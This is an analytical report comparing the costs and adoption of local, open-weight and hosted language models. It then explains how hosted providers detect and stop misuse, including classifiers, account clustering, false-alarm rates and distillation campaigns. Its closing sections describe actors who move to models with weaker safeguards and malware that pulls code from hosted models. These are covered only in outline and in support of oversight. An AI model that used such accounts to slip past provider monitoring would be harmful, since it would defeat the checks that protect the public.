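Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, estimated how many months of API fees would pay for a firm's own hardware. Small models, with up to 32 billion parameters, ran on a $2,000 graphics card that would pay for itself in 0.3 to 3 months. Hardware for medium-sized models cost $15,000 to $30,000 and would pay for itself in 2 to 34 months. For the largest models, it cost $60,000 to $240,000 and would take 4 to 69 months. Much of the variation comes from API prices. Hardware for gpt-oss-120b would pay for itself in 4 months at a firm that had been using Claude 4 Opus, but would take 31 months at one that had been using the much cheaper GPT-5.

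Pan and colleagues assumed that the hardware runs at full speed for eight hours every working day, and they left out staff costs. At that rate, the $2,000 card would produce around 100 million tokens a month or more. But they recommend it to firms that use fewer than 10 million tokens a month, and give the same payback period of up to 3 months. At 10 million tokens a month, a card running the 32-billion-parameter model EXAONE 4.0 would take about 29 months to pay for itself against GPT-5's prices, compared with 2.3 months in the study. The firm would save about $70 a month, roughly the cost of an hour or two of a technician's time.

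The study also compares an open-weight model on the firm's own machine with a closed model on someone else's, so much of the saving may come from changing models rather than from leaving hosting. OpenRouter's August 2025 price for a hosted gpt-oss-120b was 15 cents per million input tokens and 60 cents per million output tokens. Compared with paying that price, the firm's $30,000 of hardware would take about 60 years to pay off. That estimate uses the study's assumed speed of 220 tokens a second, which is slow for a server that batches many requests. At ten times that speed, the payback would fall to about four years, but only if the firm had 1.4 billion tokens of work a month.

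In *The Reasoning Tax*, Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) compared the cost of running the same open-weight models on an owned machine and through an API. All three work for the infrastructure group of Lenovo, which sells servers. They measured how fast a machine with eight Nvidia B300 chips could run each model, and put the machine's total cost over five years at $1.013 million, including power, cooling and maintenance. At a steady full load, a token from the owned machine cost between one twenty-sixth and one half of the API price.

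The last column below divides the owned cost by the API price to show how busy the server must be to break even. This assumes the server costs the same whether it is busy or idle.

| Model | API price per million tokens | Owned server at full load | Break-even load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | $3.60 | $0.142 | 4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | $3.60 | $0.181 | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | $2.15 | $0.162 | 8% |
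| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | $0.30 | $0.067 | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | $0.52 | $0.196 | 38% |
| Gemma 4 31B | $0.37 | $0.192 | 52% |

A firm that ran the server at full capacity only during office hours would save money on the first three models, roughly break even on the fourth and lose money on the last two. But even 4% of the server's capacity is about 4.7 billion tokens a month. Pan and colleagues call 50 million tokens a month an extreme volume, and the server could produce that many in under 20 minutes. An organisation with a huge and steady workload can save money, but most firms could not keep the server busy enough to do so.

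The largest savings also depend on the prices hosts set. Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3-32B cost almost the same to run on the server, but Qwen3.6-27B's API price was seven times as high. A third-party host with the same machine could halve that price and still make a profit if it kept the machine reasonably busy. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that servers are cheap when fully used than that firms should own them.

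API prices have also fallen quickly, which makes long payback periods risky. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price of a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Mozilla finds that the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 became about 60 times cheaper in 45 months, with the price halving roughly every 7.6 months. If prices kept falling at that rate, the API fees a firm avoided by buying hardware would never total more than about 11 times the first month's fees, so hardware that needs more than 11 months to pay off at today's prices would never pay off. But prices can also rise. In August 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, the first increase in an open model's list price that Mozilla records.

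### How many questions a local model can answer

A local model's cost matters only if the model can do the work. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested more than 20 open-weight models, most small enough to run on a powerful personal computer, on about a million questions. Nearly half were real messages to ChatGPT, a similar number were reasoning problems, mostly in science and mathematics, and the rest came from two multiple-choice exams. For the ChatGPT messages, another language model compared each answer with one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model, and an answer counted as a success if it was judged at least as good. On the other questions, the tested model had to give the correct answer.

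The best local model of 2023, Mixtral 8x7B, succeeded on 23.2% of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B reached 48.7% in 2024, and gpt-oss-120b reached 71.3% in 2025. Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold over the same period. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better hardware a factor of 1.7.

Part of the rise in accuracy may come from a broader definition of local hardware. The study paired the 2023 model with a 24 GB GPU, the 2024 model with a 48 GB GPU and the 2025 model with a 128 GB Mac. Someone who kept the same computer would have seen less improvement.

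The chat results are also a poor measure of the gap to the best models. gpt-oss-120b scored 89.2%, while GPT-5 scored 81.9%. Either most everyday messages are too easy to separate good models from the best, or the judging model's scores were biased toward certain kinds of answer. Differences were clearer on hard problems. On the most difficult group of reasoning questions, local models improved from 3% in 2023 to only 5% in 2025.

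A higher figure from the study, 88.7%, is the share of questions that at least one local model answered successfully. A user could reach that figure in practice only by knowing in advance which model to ask.

All of these results are for single-turn queries, in which a person sends one message and gets one answer. They don't cover long conversations or agents that work through a task in many steps. An agent that is right 95% of the time at each step, with no chance to correct itself, completes a 20-step task correctly 36% of the time. A small gap between models on single questions can therefore become a large one on long tasks.

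Saad-Falcon and colleagues also simulated sending each question to a small model on a Mac if that model could answer it, and to Qwen3-235B in a data centre if not. With a system that chose the right model 80% of the time, this cut energy use by 64% and cost by 59%. Most of the saving came from using smaller models. The cost figure uses OpenRouter's prices for hosted models, so a firm could save about as much money by sending easy questions to a small hosted model.

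### Two different lags

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and models that fit on a user's own machine are further behind. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that the best open-weight models of any size were four months behind on average between January and May 2026. On its index, which combines many tests, the gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate of the lag, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

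The four-month figure uses a lenient standard. Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the test scores and counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. Requiring a higher score outright would lengthen the lag to six months. Even six months may understate the lag, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models.

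Other measurements of how far open models lag behind closed ones give a similar range. The blogger yaroslavvb (2026) found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, though the best closed model by then scored nine points higher. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in September 2026 on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, and six to seven months in October on cyber tasks.

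These lags matter most to someone who uses open-weight models through a host. Few people could run the models themselves. Kimi K2, for example, has a trillion parameters, and Pan and colleagues estimate that it needs 16 data-centre cards costing $240,000 in total.

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models that fit on one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 lag 6 to 12 months behind the leading models. The lag was shortest (6.3 months) on an index of many tests and longest (12.4 months) on a site where people vote for the answer they prefer. Small open models are more likely to be tuned for particular tests, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer.

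The estimate also assumes fairly short conversations. A 32 GB card can hold a model of about 40 billion parameters at 4 bits each and 8,000 tokens of text. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, can average 20,000 tokens. Text of that length would need about 15 GB of memory instead of 7 GB, leaving room for a model of only about 25 billion parameters.

### What each kind of hardware can run

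Mozilla reports that in September 2026, the best model that could run on one server scored 10 points below the top model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used combination of tests, and the best that could run on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. The best open model of any size was three points behind the closed leader, so about 20 of those 23 points came from the need to fit on one processor.

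The same computer can become much more useful as models improve. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open model that could run on the most expensive MacBook Pro, which had 128 GB of memory throughout. The best model's score on the same index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. The newest model fits on the laptop only when heavily compressed, which may make it less accurate. In Saad-Falcon and colleagues' tests, each halving of the bits per parameter, from 16 to 8 and then to 4, lowered accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points.

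Phones are far more limited. *Less Is More* (Oliveira, 2026) describes adding models of 0.6 and 2.6 billion parameters to an Android word game. The models were meant to generate whole puzzles, each with a word, a category, a difficulty rating and five hints. They produced words of the wrong length and badly formatted answers, so Oliveira took the words from a prepared list and had the model write only three short hints. The game uses ready-made hints if the model fails.

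### Memory prices

Local models need memory, and data centres buy it in enormous quantities. If that demand makes memory more expensive, it could strengthen hosting's lead.

An equal rise in the price of memory would hurt local users more. Suppose a model needs 64 GB and memory rises by $5 per gigabyte. Someone who buys a machine to run the model just for themselves pays $320 more. A host that shares one copy among 64 users pays $5 more per user, plus the added cost of the memory each conversation needs. Data-centre chips use more expensive memory, but even if its price rose four times as much, the shared copy would cost only $20 more per user.

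Supply appears to be under pressure. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, and that the largest cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4. Neither finding measures what a laptop buyer pays for memory, and rising spending on data centres would not by itself prove that data centres caused an increase in memory prices. Saad-Falcon and colleagues claim only that sustained increases in memory prices could slow the spread of larger local models.

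The effect would not raise the cost of using machines that people already own. Hosts short of capacity may also raise their own prices, which would push some customers towards local models, and high memory prices give manufacturers a reason to build more factories. The feedback loop would therefore be strongest while memory was in short supply and many users were about to buy new machines.

A mass move to local models could make memory scarce. If 64 people who now share one 64 GB copy of a model each needed their own, the total memory for those copies would rise 64-fold. Local deployment would then have diminishing returns.

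### Wanting the best model or a good enough one

If open models' lag stays constant, someone who always wants the best model never has a capability reason to switch to a local one, and the practical difference can even grow. Mozilla used data from METR, a research organisation that measures the tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a person. Closed models' task length doubled every 5.5 months, and open models were about 4.4 months behind, so closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. If closed models could complete 10-hour tasks, open ones could complete tasks of a little under 6 hours. A year later, with the same lag, the figures would be about 45 and 26 hours, and the difference would have grown from about 4 hours to 19.

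The lag may not stay constant. In the same data, open models' task length was doubling every 3.9 months, fast enough to close the gap eventually, but Epoch AI's broader index shows the lag growing slightly. Both comparisons include open models of any size, so neither shows whether models small enough to run on personal machines are catching up.

Even if local models always lag behind hosted ones, they will eventually be good enough for a user whose needs are fixed, such as an insurer sorting letters by department. If hosted models became good enough in January 2025, and models that fit on one card were a year behind, the insurer could sort its letters locally from January 2026. Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that work moved from mainframes to personal computers when the smaller machines could meet users' needs, rather than when they overtook mainframes in raw performance.

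The insurer would not necessarily save money by moving from a hosted model to its own server. If it receives 10,000 letters a month, each 500 tokens long, using gpt-oss-120b to read them all would cost 75 cents a month at the August 2025 hosted price. Saving that amount would never pay for a server. But such a small bill would not be a reason to stay with a host either, so the decision would depend on privacy, the insurer's staff and the software it has already built.

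## Usage data on switching between models and hosts

Records from routing services show whether customers leave a model when a better or cheaper one appears. The web-hosting company Vercel runs one such service, AI Gateway. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*, the first of its monthly reports, covers seven months of traffic from more than 200,000 teams.

Open-weight models' share of AI Gateway's tokens rose from about a ninth to more than half in four months. The figures for April to July 2026 come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), and those for August come from Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026).

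| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

Kitson gives April's token share as 13%, probably because Vercel revises earlier months. By October the share had passed 70%, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026).

Vercel's open-weight shares for June and July count only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, four developers that serve their own open-weight models through the gateway. The shares understate open-weight use because they leave out models such as Qwen and gpt-oss. Every token in the open-weight column for those months therefore went to a hosted model.

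Open-weight models can gain share without anyone leaving a closed model. AI Gateway's total token volume grew by 59% in July. The share going to models not counted as open-weight fell from 71% in June to about 64% in July, but their volume still grew by 43%.

Google, however, lost traffic. In April it had the largest share of tokens of any developer, at 38%. Between June and July its share fell from 24.0% to 10.7%, which works out to about 29% fewer tokens. Vercel reports that most of the lost share went to DeepSeek and that the change was concentrated in consumer uses such as personal assistants.

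Closed models still accounted for most of the spending. Based on the August figures, their tokens cost nearly eight times as much, on average, as those from open-weight models. Vercel values all requests at list price, so its spending shares don't reflect discounts. DeepSeek's price rise in August would also have increased its share of spending even if its usage had not grown.

The investor Tunguz (2025) saw a similar pattern in OpenRouter's 2025 traffic, where even very large price differences did not shift all demand to open models. Customers may stay with expensive models because the answers are better or because switching would be difficult or expensive, and spending shares can't distinguish between these reasons. The quick success of expensive new models supports the first explanation. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra joined AI Gateway on 3 September at twice the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Kitson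 reports that within two days it accounted for a third of spending on OpenAI's models. Nobody had built anything around Astra by then, though its buyers may have been tied to OpenAI in other ways.

### OpenRouter's rankings

By Mozilla's count, eight of the ten models with the most tokens on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight. Google had led in weekly text requests for 51 weeks until DeepSeek overtook it on 3 August.

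In early December, OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* had only two models from Anthropic or OpenAI in the week's top ten. Together they handled 12% of the ten models' tokens, while two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash handled 62%. Positions can change quickly. Tencent's Hy4 flash was fifth that week after losing 65% of its volume in seven days.

Tunguz points out that the rankings leave out requests sent directly to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Price also affects which models appear there, since one model in the December top ten was free.

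### Changing models without changing vendors

Individual models turn over even faster than vendors do. In July, models added to AI Gateway in the previous six months processed 81% of its tokens. In November, Cawley (2026) reported in *Teams are moving to new models* that models had a half-life of six weeks in Vercel's data.

Some of this turnover is between models from the same vendor, so a customer can change models several times a year and still pay the same company. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had taken over most of the Sonnet family's traffic by its first full month, although the older versions were still available. In August, nine in ten of the teams using Claude Fable 5 reduced their use of it, and more of them moved to Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5 than to any other model. Anthropic has received at least 61% of AI Gateway spending every month since December 2025.

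Vercel also followed the thousands of teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July. Three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models, and three in five changed at least a quarter. These figures, too, count both upgrades within a model family and moves to another vendor. The launch of Jev, a specialised model from TypeSafe AI, is better evidence that teams will try a new vendor. Almost 13% of paying teams used it within 24 hours.

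Many teams use several models at once. In April, teams that made between 1,000 and 10,000 requests a month used three models regularly on average, and teams that made more than 10 million used 35. Vercel defines regular use as at least 100 requests in the month. For a team making 10 million requests, that is one in 100,000, so many of the 35 models may receive very few of the requests.

Vercel says that switching from one model developer to another at this scale is "closer to a config change than to a vendor migration". Vercel sells a routing service that makes switching this easy, and so does OpenRouter. OpenRouter's co-founder Alex Atallah, quoted by Claw Times, puts the share of teams running three or more models at around 70%. His figure and Vercel's are plausible for teams that use a router, but many of those teams presumably chose one because they wanted to switch easily. A firm that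 has built everything around one vendor's interface has little reason to use a router.

Even the way multi-vendor use is defined can make it look more common than it is. Databricks, which runs a third gateway for thousands of enterprises, counts every vendor a company has used since 20 July 2026, so a company that tried a second vendor once in August would still count as using two in November.

### Payments by firms and consumers

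Payment records cover customers who don't use a router. Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, counts its customers' card and invoice payments to AI vendors. OpenAI had an early lead among these businesses, but Anthropic passed it for the first time in April 2026, when 34.4% paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). By July the shares were 43.5% and 39.7%, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*.

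A firm that starts paying Anthropic may still be paying OpenAI. Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026), found in February that 16% of businesses paid both, up from 8% a year earlier. Kharazian offers two explanations. Different departments may prefer different tools, in which case the overlap could last, or firms may be testing a second vendor before choosing one, in which case it should shrink.

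Paying consumers seem to leave AI services easily. *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a working paper by Mark Egan, Dominic Russel, Claire Shi and Vincent Yao on US card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. People who paid for these services often switched or cancelled. Only 2.9% of consumers in the main data paid for at least one of the services in April 2026. Someone who cancels may keep using a free version, which card payment data would not show.

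Tunguz reports that AI models retain from less than 10% to about 40% of their customers after five months, and assumes that software companies retain roughly 90%. The low rates for AI models are evidence against strong lock-in, but they could include people who tried a model briefly and had nothing invested in it.

Ramp's evidence on open-weight models is less direct. The share of AI-buying businesses that paid for a platform offering many models, including open-weight ones, rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July. Kharazian's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* gives a later figure of 6.4% of AI-buying businesses, or 3.6% of all businesses on Ramp. Kharazian thinks actual open-weight use is probably lower, because the platforms also sell access to closed models. But the figures also miss firms that download a free model and run it on their own servers, since they pay no platform to do so.

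Some firms have moved work from a closed model to an open-weight one. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reports that Thomson Reuters built its own model from Alibaba's Qwen for document-review tasks that used to run on Claude. Nolan calls the model "in-house", but that describes who developed it, and Thomson Reuters could still be running it on a cloud provider's machines.

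### Why surveys give different answers

Surveys by Menlo Ventures, a venture-capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, found that open models' share of enterprise AI workloads fell from 19% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. According to the blogger kcalhoon's summary of Menlo's findings, Anthropic received 40% of enterprise spending, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, which leaves 12% for everyone else. Menlo's results may conflict less with Vercel's than they seem to, because open-weight models' share of tokens on Vercel was also only 11% in April 2026, before the rapid growth began.

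Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), another investor in AI companies, surveyed 100 chief information officers in 2025. It found 37% used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. But some said switching was becoming harder as they built agents, because they had tuned prompts and safeguards to a particular model. A router can redirect a request with one line of code, but it does not redo that tuning.

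Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source AI, surveyed developers in May 2026 with the research company SlashData. Half used both open and closed models, 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed ones, so 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. Of the developers who had adopted open models, 51% had put one into production, compared with 63% for closed models. If those rates hold for everyone in the survey, about 40% of developers had an open model in production and about 45% had a closed one.

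The table shows how much the answer depends on what is counted and among whom.

| Source | What it counts | Among whom | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitson | Tokens sent to open-weight models, August 2026 | All AI Gateway traffic | 56% |
| Kitson | Spending on open-weight models, August 2026 | All AI Gateway spending, at list prices | 14% |
| Vercel | Running at least one open-weight model in production, June 2026 | AI Gateway's enterprise customers | About 1 in 8 |
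| Ramp | Paying for a platform that offers open-weight models, July 2026 | Ramp's AI-buying businesses | 6.1% |
| Mozilla | Any use of open models, May 2026 | Surveyed developers | 79% |
| Mozilla | Use of open models only, May 2026 | Surveyed developers | 29% |

A single firm can look different in each row. Suppose an insurer sorts millions of letters with DeepSeek's model and writes its replies to complaints with Claude. Most of its tokens go to an open-weight model, but most of its money may go to Anthropic. Its developers count as users of both open-weight and closed models. If it buys directly from DeepSeek and Anthropic, it does not appear among Ramp's platform customers.

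A few heavy users can also greatly change a token share. Vercel found that open-weight models accounted for 29% of tokens in June, although only about one in eight enterprise customers ran one in production. The two figures use different definitions of open-weight, and the token share includes smaller customers, but the gap is still a reason not to read 29% of tokens as 29% of firms.

Together, the records are fairly good evidence against strong vendor lock-in among customers of routing services, and weaker evidence against it among businesses in general. They also show that lock-in to closed models has not kept high-volume, inexpensive work from moving. It is harder to tell whether lock-in holds back expensive work, because better answers are worth the most there and customers may be staying for quality.

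### The obstacles developers name

Mozilla also asked about the difficulties of using open models. The most common answers among 1,411 respondents were the cost of computing infrastructure (27%), concerns about security, privacy or compliance (26%), and a lack of specialised support (22%). Only 12% reported no major difficulty.

Running a model locally can raise security concerns, even though privacy is one of the main reasons to do it, because the firm must secure the system and satisfy its auditors. Closed vendors usually include standard security certifications. The concern was most common in South Asia, at 39%, and least common in Greater China, at 18%.

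Former users of open models mentioned operational problems more often than current users did, but the two groups mentioned cost and compliance about equally often. Larger companies were more likely than smaller ones to get closed models into production, but size made little difference with open models. Mozilla concludes that the problem is a shortage of good tools, not of money or capability.

Third-party hosts can take over much of this work, so the obstacles hold back local deployment more than open-weight models in general. These obstacles could also help explain why an insurer that leaves a closed model would choose a host over its own server. That choice would be a sign of path dependence only if the earlier popularity of hosting had caused the shortage of tools and technicians, because a new technology can lack both simply because it is new.

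### Counting local use

Routing data can't show how much work has moved to users' own machines, and such moves can make open-weight use appear to fall when it hasn't. Suppose 100 tokens pass through a gateway and 56 go to open-weight models. If customers then move 20 of those 56 to their own servers, the open-weight share of the gateway's traffic falls from 56% to 45% (36 of 80), although every request still goes to the same model.

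Subtracting hosted use from total use doesn't work either, because nobody has a reliable figure for either. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) calls all existing measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise". Lambert relies mainly on the hosting companies Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI, and on OpenRouter's traffic. Amazon and Microsoft probably also host a great deal of open-weight use, but Lambert has not seen either company report it separately.

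Download counts are the easiest substitute to find. Constellation Research notes that downloads and local experiments showed plenty of interest from developers, but that it was hard to tell from them how much production use would follow. One downloaded copy might serve an entire hospital or sit unused on a laptop. Automated systems may fetch the same file many times, while a firm may download it once and copy it to a hundred machines. Third-party hosts also download the files, so some downloads lead to hosted use.

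The request counts that Ollama may collect would come closer to measuring use. However, they would cover only people who run Ollama, and they would have to exclude requests to its cloud models. They would also omit a hospital that runs a model on a server with no internet connection.

Hardware sales indicate how many people could run a model but don't measure how many do. Most buyers of a powerful graphics card may want it for games. Sales of server chips don't distinguish hosting companies from firms that run their own models, because both buy the same chips. Figures for new sales also exclude the machines people already own.

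Surveys can ask directly where a model runs, but the wording matters. A respondent might describe a model on a rented cloud machine as self-hosted, though the firm does not own the hardware. A manager may not know that employees run models on their laptops, and anyone using a local model for fraud is unlikely to answer honestly. Even an accurate survey would usually count firms, but the share of their requests that run on their own hardware would be more useful. A researcher could approximate this share by asking the same firms every year what percentage of their tokens they process this way, and checking a sample of the answers against server logs.

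## What hosting lets a provider see and stop

A host can notice misuse only if it inspects traffic, keeps some record of it and employs people to follow up on what they find. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists six steps in the company's own work: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share.

### From a request to a closed account

Detection often starts with a classifier, a program that scores requests or answers for signs of banned use. It can block a request immediately, or let it through and flag the account. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) explain in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that Anthropic blocks some requests to its most capable models in real time, such as those for developing ransomware. Riskier work that could help attackers or defenders goes through a programme for verified security professionals.

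Some misuse looks innocent when each request is viewed alone. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group of dating apps on which Claude played about three in four of the people that American customers saw. Claude sent roughly 2.36 million messages in two weeks, and customers paid to keep chatting. The operators' instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the charges. Google had a similar problem with HONESTCUE, malware that gets code from Gemini and runs it on the victim's computer. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the malware's prompt would probably not look malicious to anyone who didn't know where it came from.

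To find such cases, a provider has to compare records, which is one reason for the 30-day retention periods described earlier. It can then group activity by account, and accounts by who controls them. Anthropic traced about 70 supposedly independent news sites to one account and a French advertising agency, partly because the sites shared infrastructure. The sites had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.

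Closing accounts one by one achieves little against an organisation that has thousands. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of suspicious accounts and act against all of them together.

An account used for attacks can also belong to a victim. In one case, criminals broke into a company, stole an API key and used it for about three weeks to attack others. Their requests appeared under the key owner's name. A person has to work out what happened, because closing the account would punish the victim.

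Investigators also rely on outsiders. OpenAI began looking into a Cambodian scam operation after a lead from WhatsApp, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). A tip from a group that tracks Russia's Wagner mercenaries led Anthropic to a Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic who was preparing propaganda for a local radio station. Hosting still mattered in both cases, because the provider could examine and close the account after receiving the tip.

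After closing the dating apps' accounts, Anthropic gave information about the apps to Apple and Google, which could remove the apps although Anthropic could not. It also told other AI developers how the operators had used their models.

### Why most alarms are false

Misuse is rare, so even an accurate detector mostly flags innocent people. Suppose 100 of a provider's 10 million accounts are malicious, and its detector flags 99% of them and 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 99 malicious accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones, so about 1% of its flags would be right. If the provider closed every flagged account, it would cut off about 100 innocent customers for each malicious one.

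A detector with a tenth as many false alarms would still flag about 1,000 innocent accounts, and only 9% of its flags would be right. Checking the original 10,099 flags by hand would take staff about 5,000 hours, at half an hour each.

Account history can shorten the queue. Suppose software examines the past month of activity on each flagged account and sends staff 90% of the malicious accounts but only 2% of the innocent ones. Staff then have 89 malicious and 200 innocent accounts to check, which takes about 145 hours. If they recognise 95% of the malicious accounts and misjudge 1% of the innocent ones, the provider closes about 85 malicious accounts and two innocent ones, and leaves about 15 malicious ones open.

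Keeping a history of each user's flagged requests also protects heavy users from being mistaken for attackers. If a detector wrongly flags one request in 1,000 at random, someone who sends 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of at least one false flag, but only about a 0.06% chance of six or more. If the detector catches each malicious request with a probability of only 5%, it still has about a 94% chance of catching at least six of the 200 sent by an attacker. A provider that acts on six flags instead of one can spare nearly all innocent users and still find most persistent attackers.

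These figures assume that false alarms are random, but many are not. An insurer's fraud investigator may ask about phishing emails every day, and a month of these requests looks more suspicious than a single request. To recognize the false alarm, a reviewer needs to know the investigator's job, and may have to ask the insurer.

### Studying usage without identifying users

Providers also analyse conversations to learn what people do with their models. Anthropic introduced a tool for this, Clio, in December 2024. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details, then software groups similar summaries and gives each group a title. Clio discards groups with too few users, and analysts see the rest. Anthropic first published results from a million conversations and later used Clio for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use AI at work. OpenAI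 and outside economists had software label the messages for *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) so that no researcher needed to read them.

These studies monitor usage but are poorly suited to detecting misuse, because the minimum group size that protects an unusual but innocent user also hides a lone attacker. They can, however, reveal a kind of use that nobody thought to write a classifier for.

The same grouping method can support enforcement if the provider keeps the link between conversations and accounts. In 2024 Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that were producing spam to manipulate search engines. Anthropic removed the accounts because the pattern across them broke its rules, even though no single conversation did. A privacy promise about a tool like Clio therefore depends on who may trace a group of conversations back to accounts.

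### What the threat reports count

Anthropic's newest threat report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, fraud and biological misuse. In one case, a single French-speaking activist used Claude against 42 targets, mainly European political parties and organisations connected with them, and got into the internal systems of at least 14.

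*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported that OpenAI closed accounts linked to Russian and Iranian propaganda campaigns in October 2026. The same month, *ChatGPT under attack?* (The News International, 2026) reported that OpenAI had tied more than 15,000 accounts to one attempt to distil its model, or train another model on its answers.

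| Source | What the provider found | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Distillation by Alibaba, May to July 2026 | Over 151 million exchanges |
| The News International | Attempted distillation of OpenAI's model | Over 15,000 accounts |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | Attempt to copy Gemini's reasoning | Over 100,000 prompts |
| Guru and colleagues | Malicious cyber activity, March 2025 to March 2026 | 832 accounts |

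We can't add these numbers or use them to rank the providers, because exchanges, accounts and prompts are different units. The three largest numbers also concern distillation, which a provider has a strong commercial reason to stop. Anthropic argues that distillation is a safety problem too, because the distilled model can acquire dangerous abilities without Claude's safeguards.

Google's reports draw on more than its own model's traffic. Google Threat Intelligence Group based its May 2026 report on Gemini, its own research and the work of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, which investigates break-ins at other organisations. Its latest report, published in November, again includes misuse of other companies' tools, along with what Google calls the first fully automated AI cyberattack, by Russian-speaking hackers. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first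 fully automated AI cyberattack*, notes that the hackers' tools favoured speed over stealth and left conspicuous traces. Investigators can find such traces on a victim's machines whichever model the attacker used, so a case in one of these reports is not necessarily evidence that monitoring a hosted model works.

Guru and colleagues also gave each of the 832 accounts in their study a risk score out of 100. Up to 35 points reflect the actor, including how clear the intent was, how skilled the person seemed and how hard they tried to avoid detection. Up to 35 more reflect how much the model could contribute to the harm, with more points for tools that can act automatically. The last 30 reflect actual or potential impact.

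The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The number of attack techniques an actor used was a poor guide to risk. The median account used 16, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. One espionage group scored the maximum of 100 with only 30 techniques, because it had built a system in which Claude carried out most stages of an attack by itself.

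The rise to 56% is hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of it. They also chose the 832 accounts from a larger group of banned accounts because these had left enough detail to analyse. An actor who hands more of an attack to Claude leaves more detail, so the selection may favour risky cases. Claude graded the actors' technical skill, though the ranking barely changed when the researchers removed that part of the score. The analysis is useful for deciding which banned accounts deserve the most attention, but it can't establish how common dangerous misuse is.

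### Undetected misuse and banned actors

A provider can count only the misuse it detects. If it bans 800 accounts one year and 1,200 the next, misuse may have risen by half, or detection may have improved. Anthropic says the cases it publishes are the most notable and novel ones rather than typical misuse.

A provider could roughly estimate how much misuse it misses. Suppose outside researchers report 20 operations that used its models, and it had already found 12 of them. That would suggest a detection rate of about 60%, though the sample would probably be biased because outsiders mostly find operations that have reached the public. The provider could also hire testers to imitate criminals and count how many its staff catch.

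Providers have just as much trouble telling where banned actors go. A few have reappeared. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (October 2025) described new accounts from a Russian propaganda operation that the company had reported on a year earlier. Anthropic saw employees of Zhipu, a Chinese developer, give up trying to copy the cyber abilities of Claude Fable and switch to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Anthropic could observe this only because Zhipu was still using one of its models. If an actor had moved to an open-weight model on its own server, Anthropic would only have seen the requests stop.

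Stopping the requests may not stop the operation either. The radio station in the Central African Republic can broadcast without Claude and, according to investigators whose work Anthropic cites, had existed since 2017. In the Latin American campaign that OpenAI disrupted, local employees who apparently did not know they were working for Russians wrote most of the research that a front organisation published. Antoniuk reports that much of this research was not AI-generated. Closing the ChatGPT accounts did not remove the campaign's staff or its false identity.

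Anthropic also states that it can't see an influence operation once the operation is live, so it relies on public reporting and data from other platforms to judge the effect. Most of the content it found had attracted little genuine attention. Operations that state broadcasters distributed reached the largest real audiences. The reports are therefore good evidence that hosting lets a provider find and interrupt some serious misuse, but much weaker evidence of how much harm this prevents.

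### Hosted services that can't read their traffic

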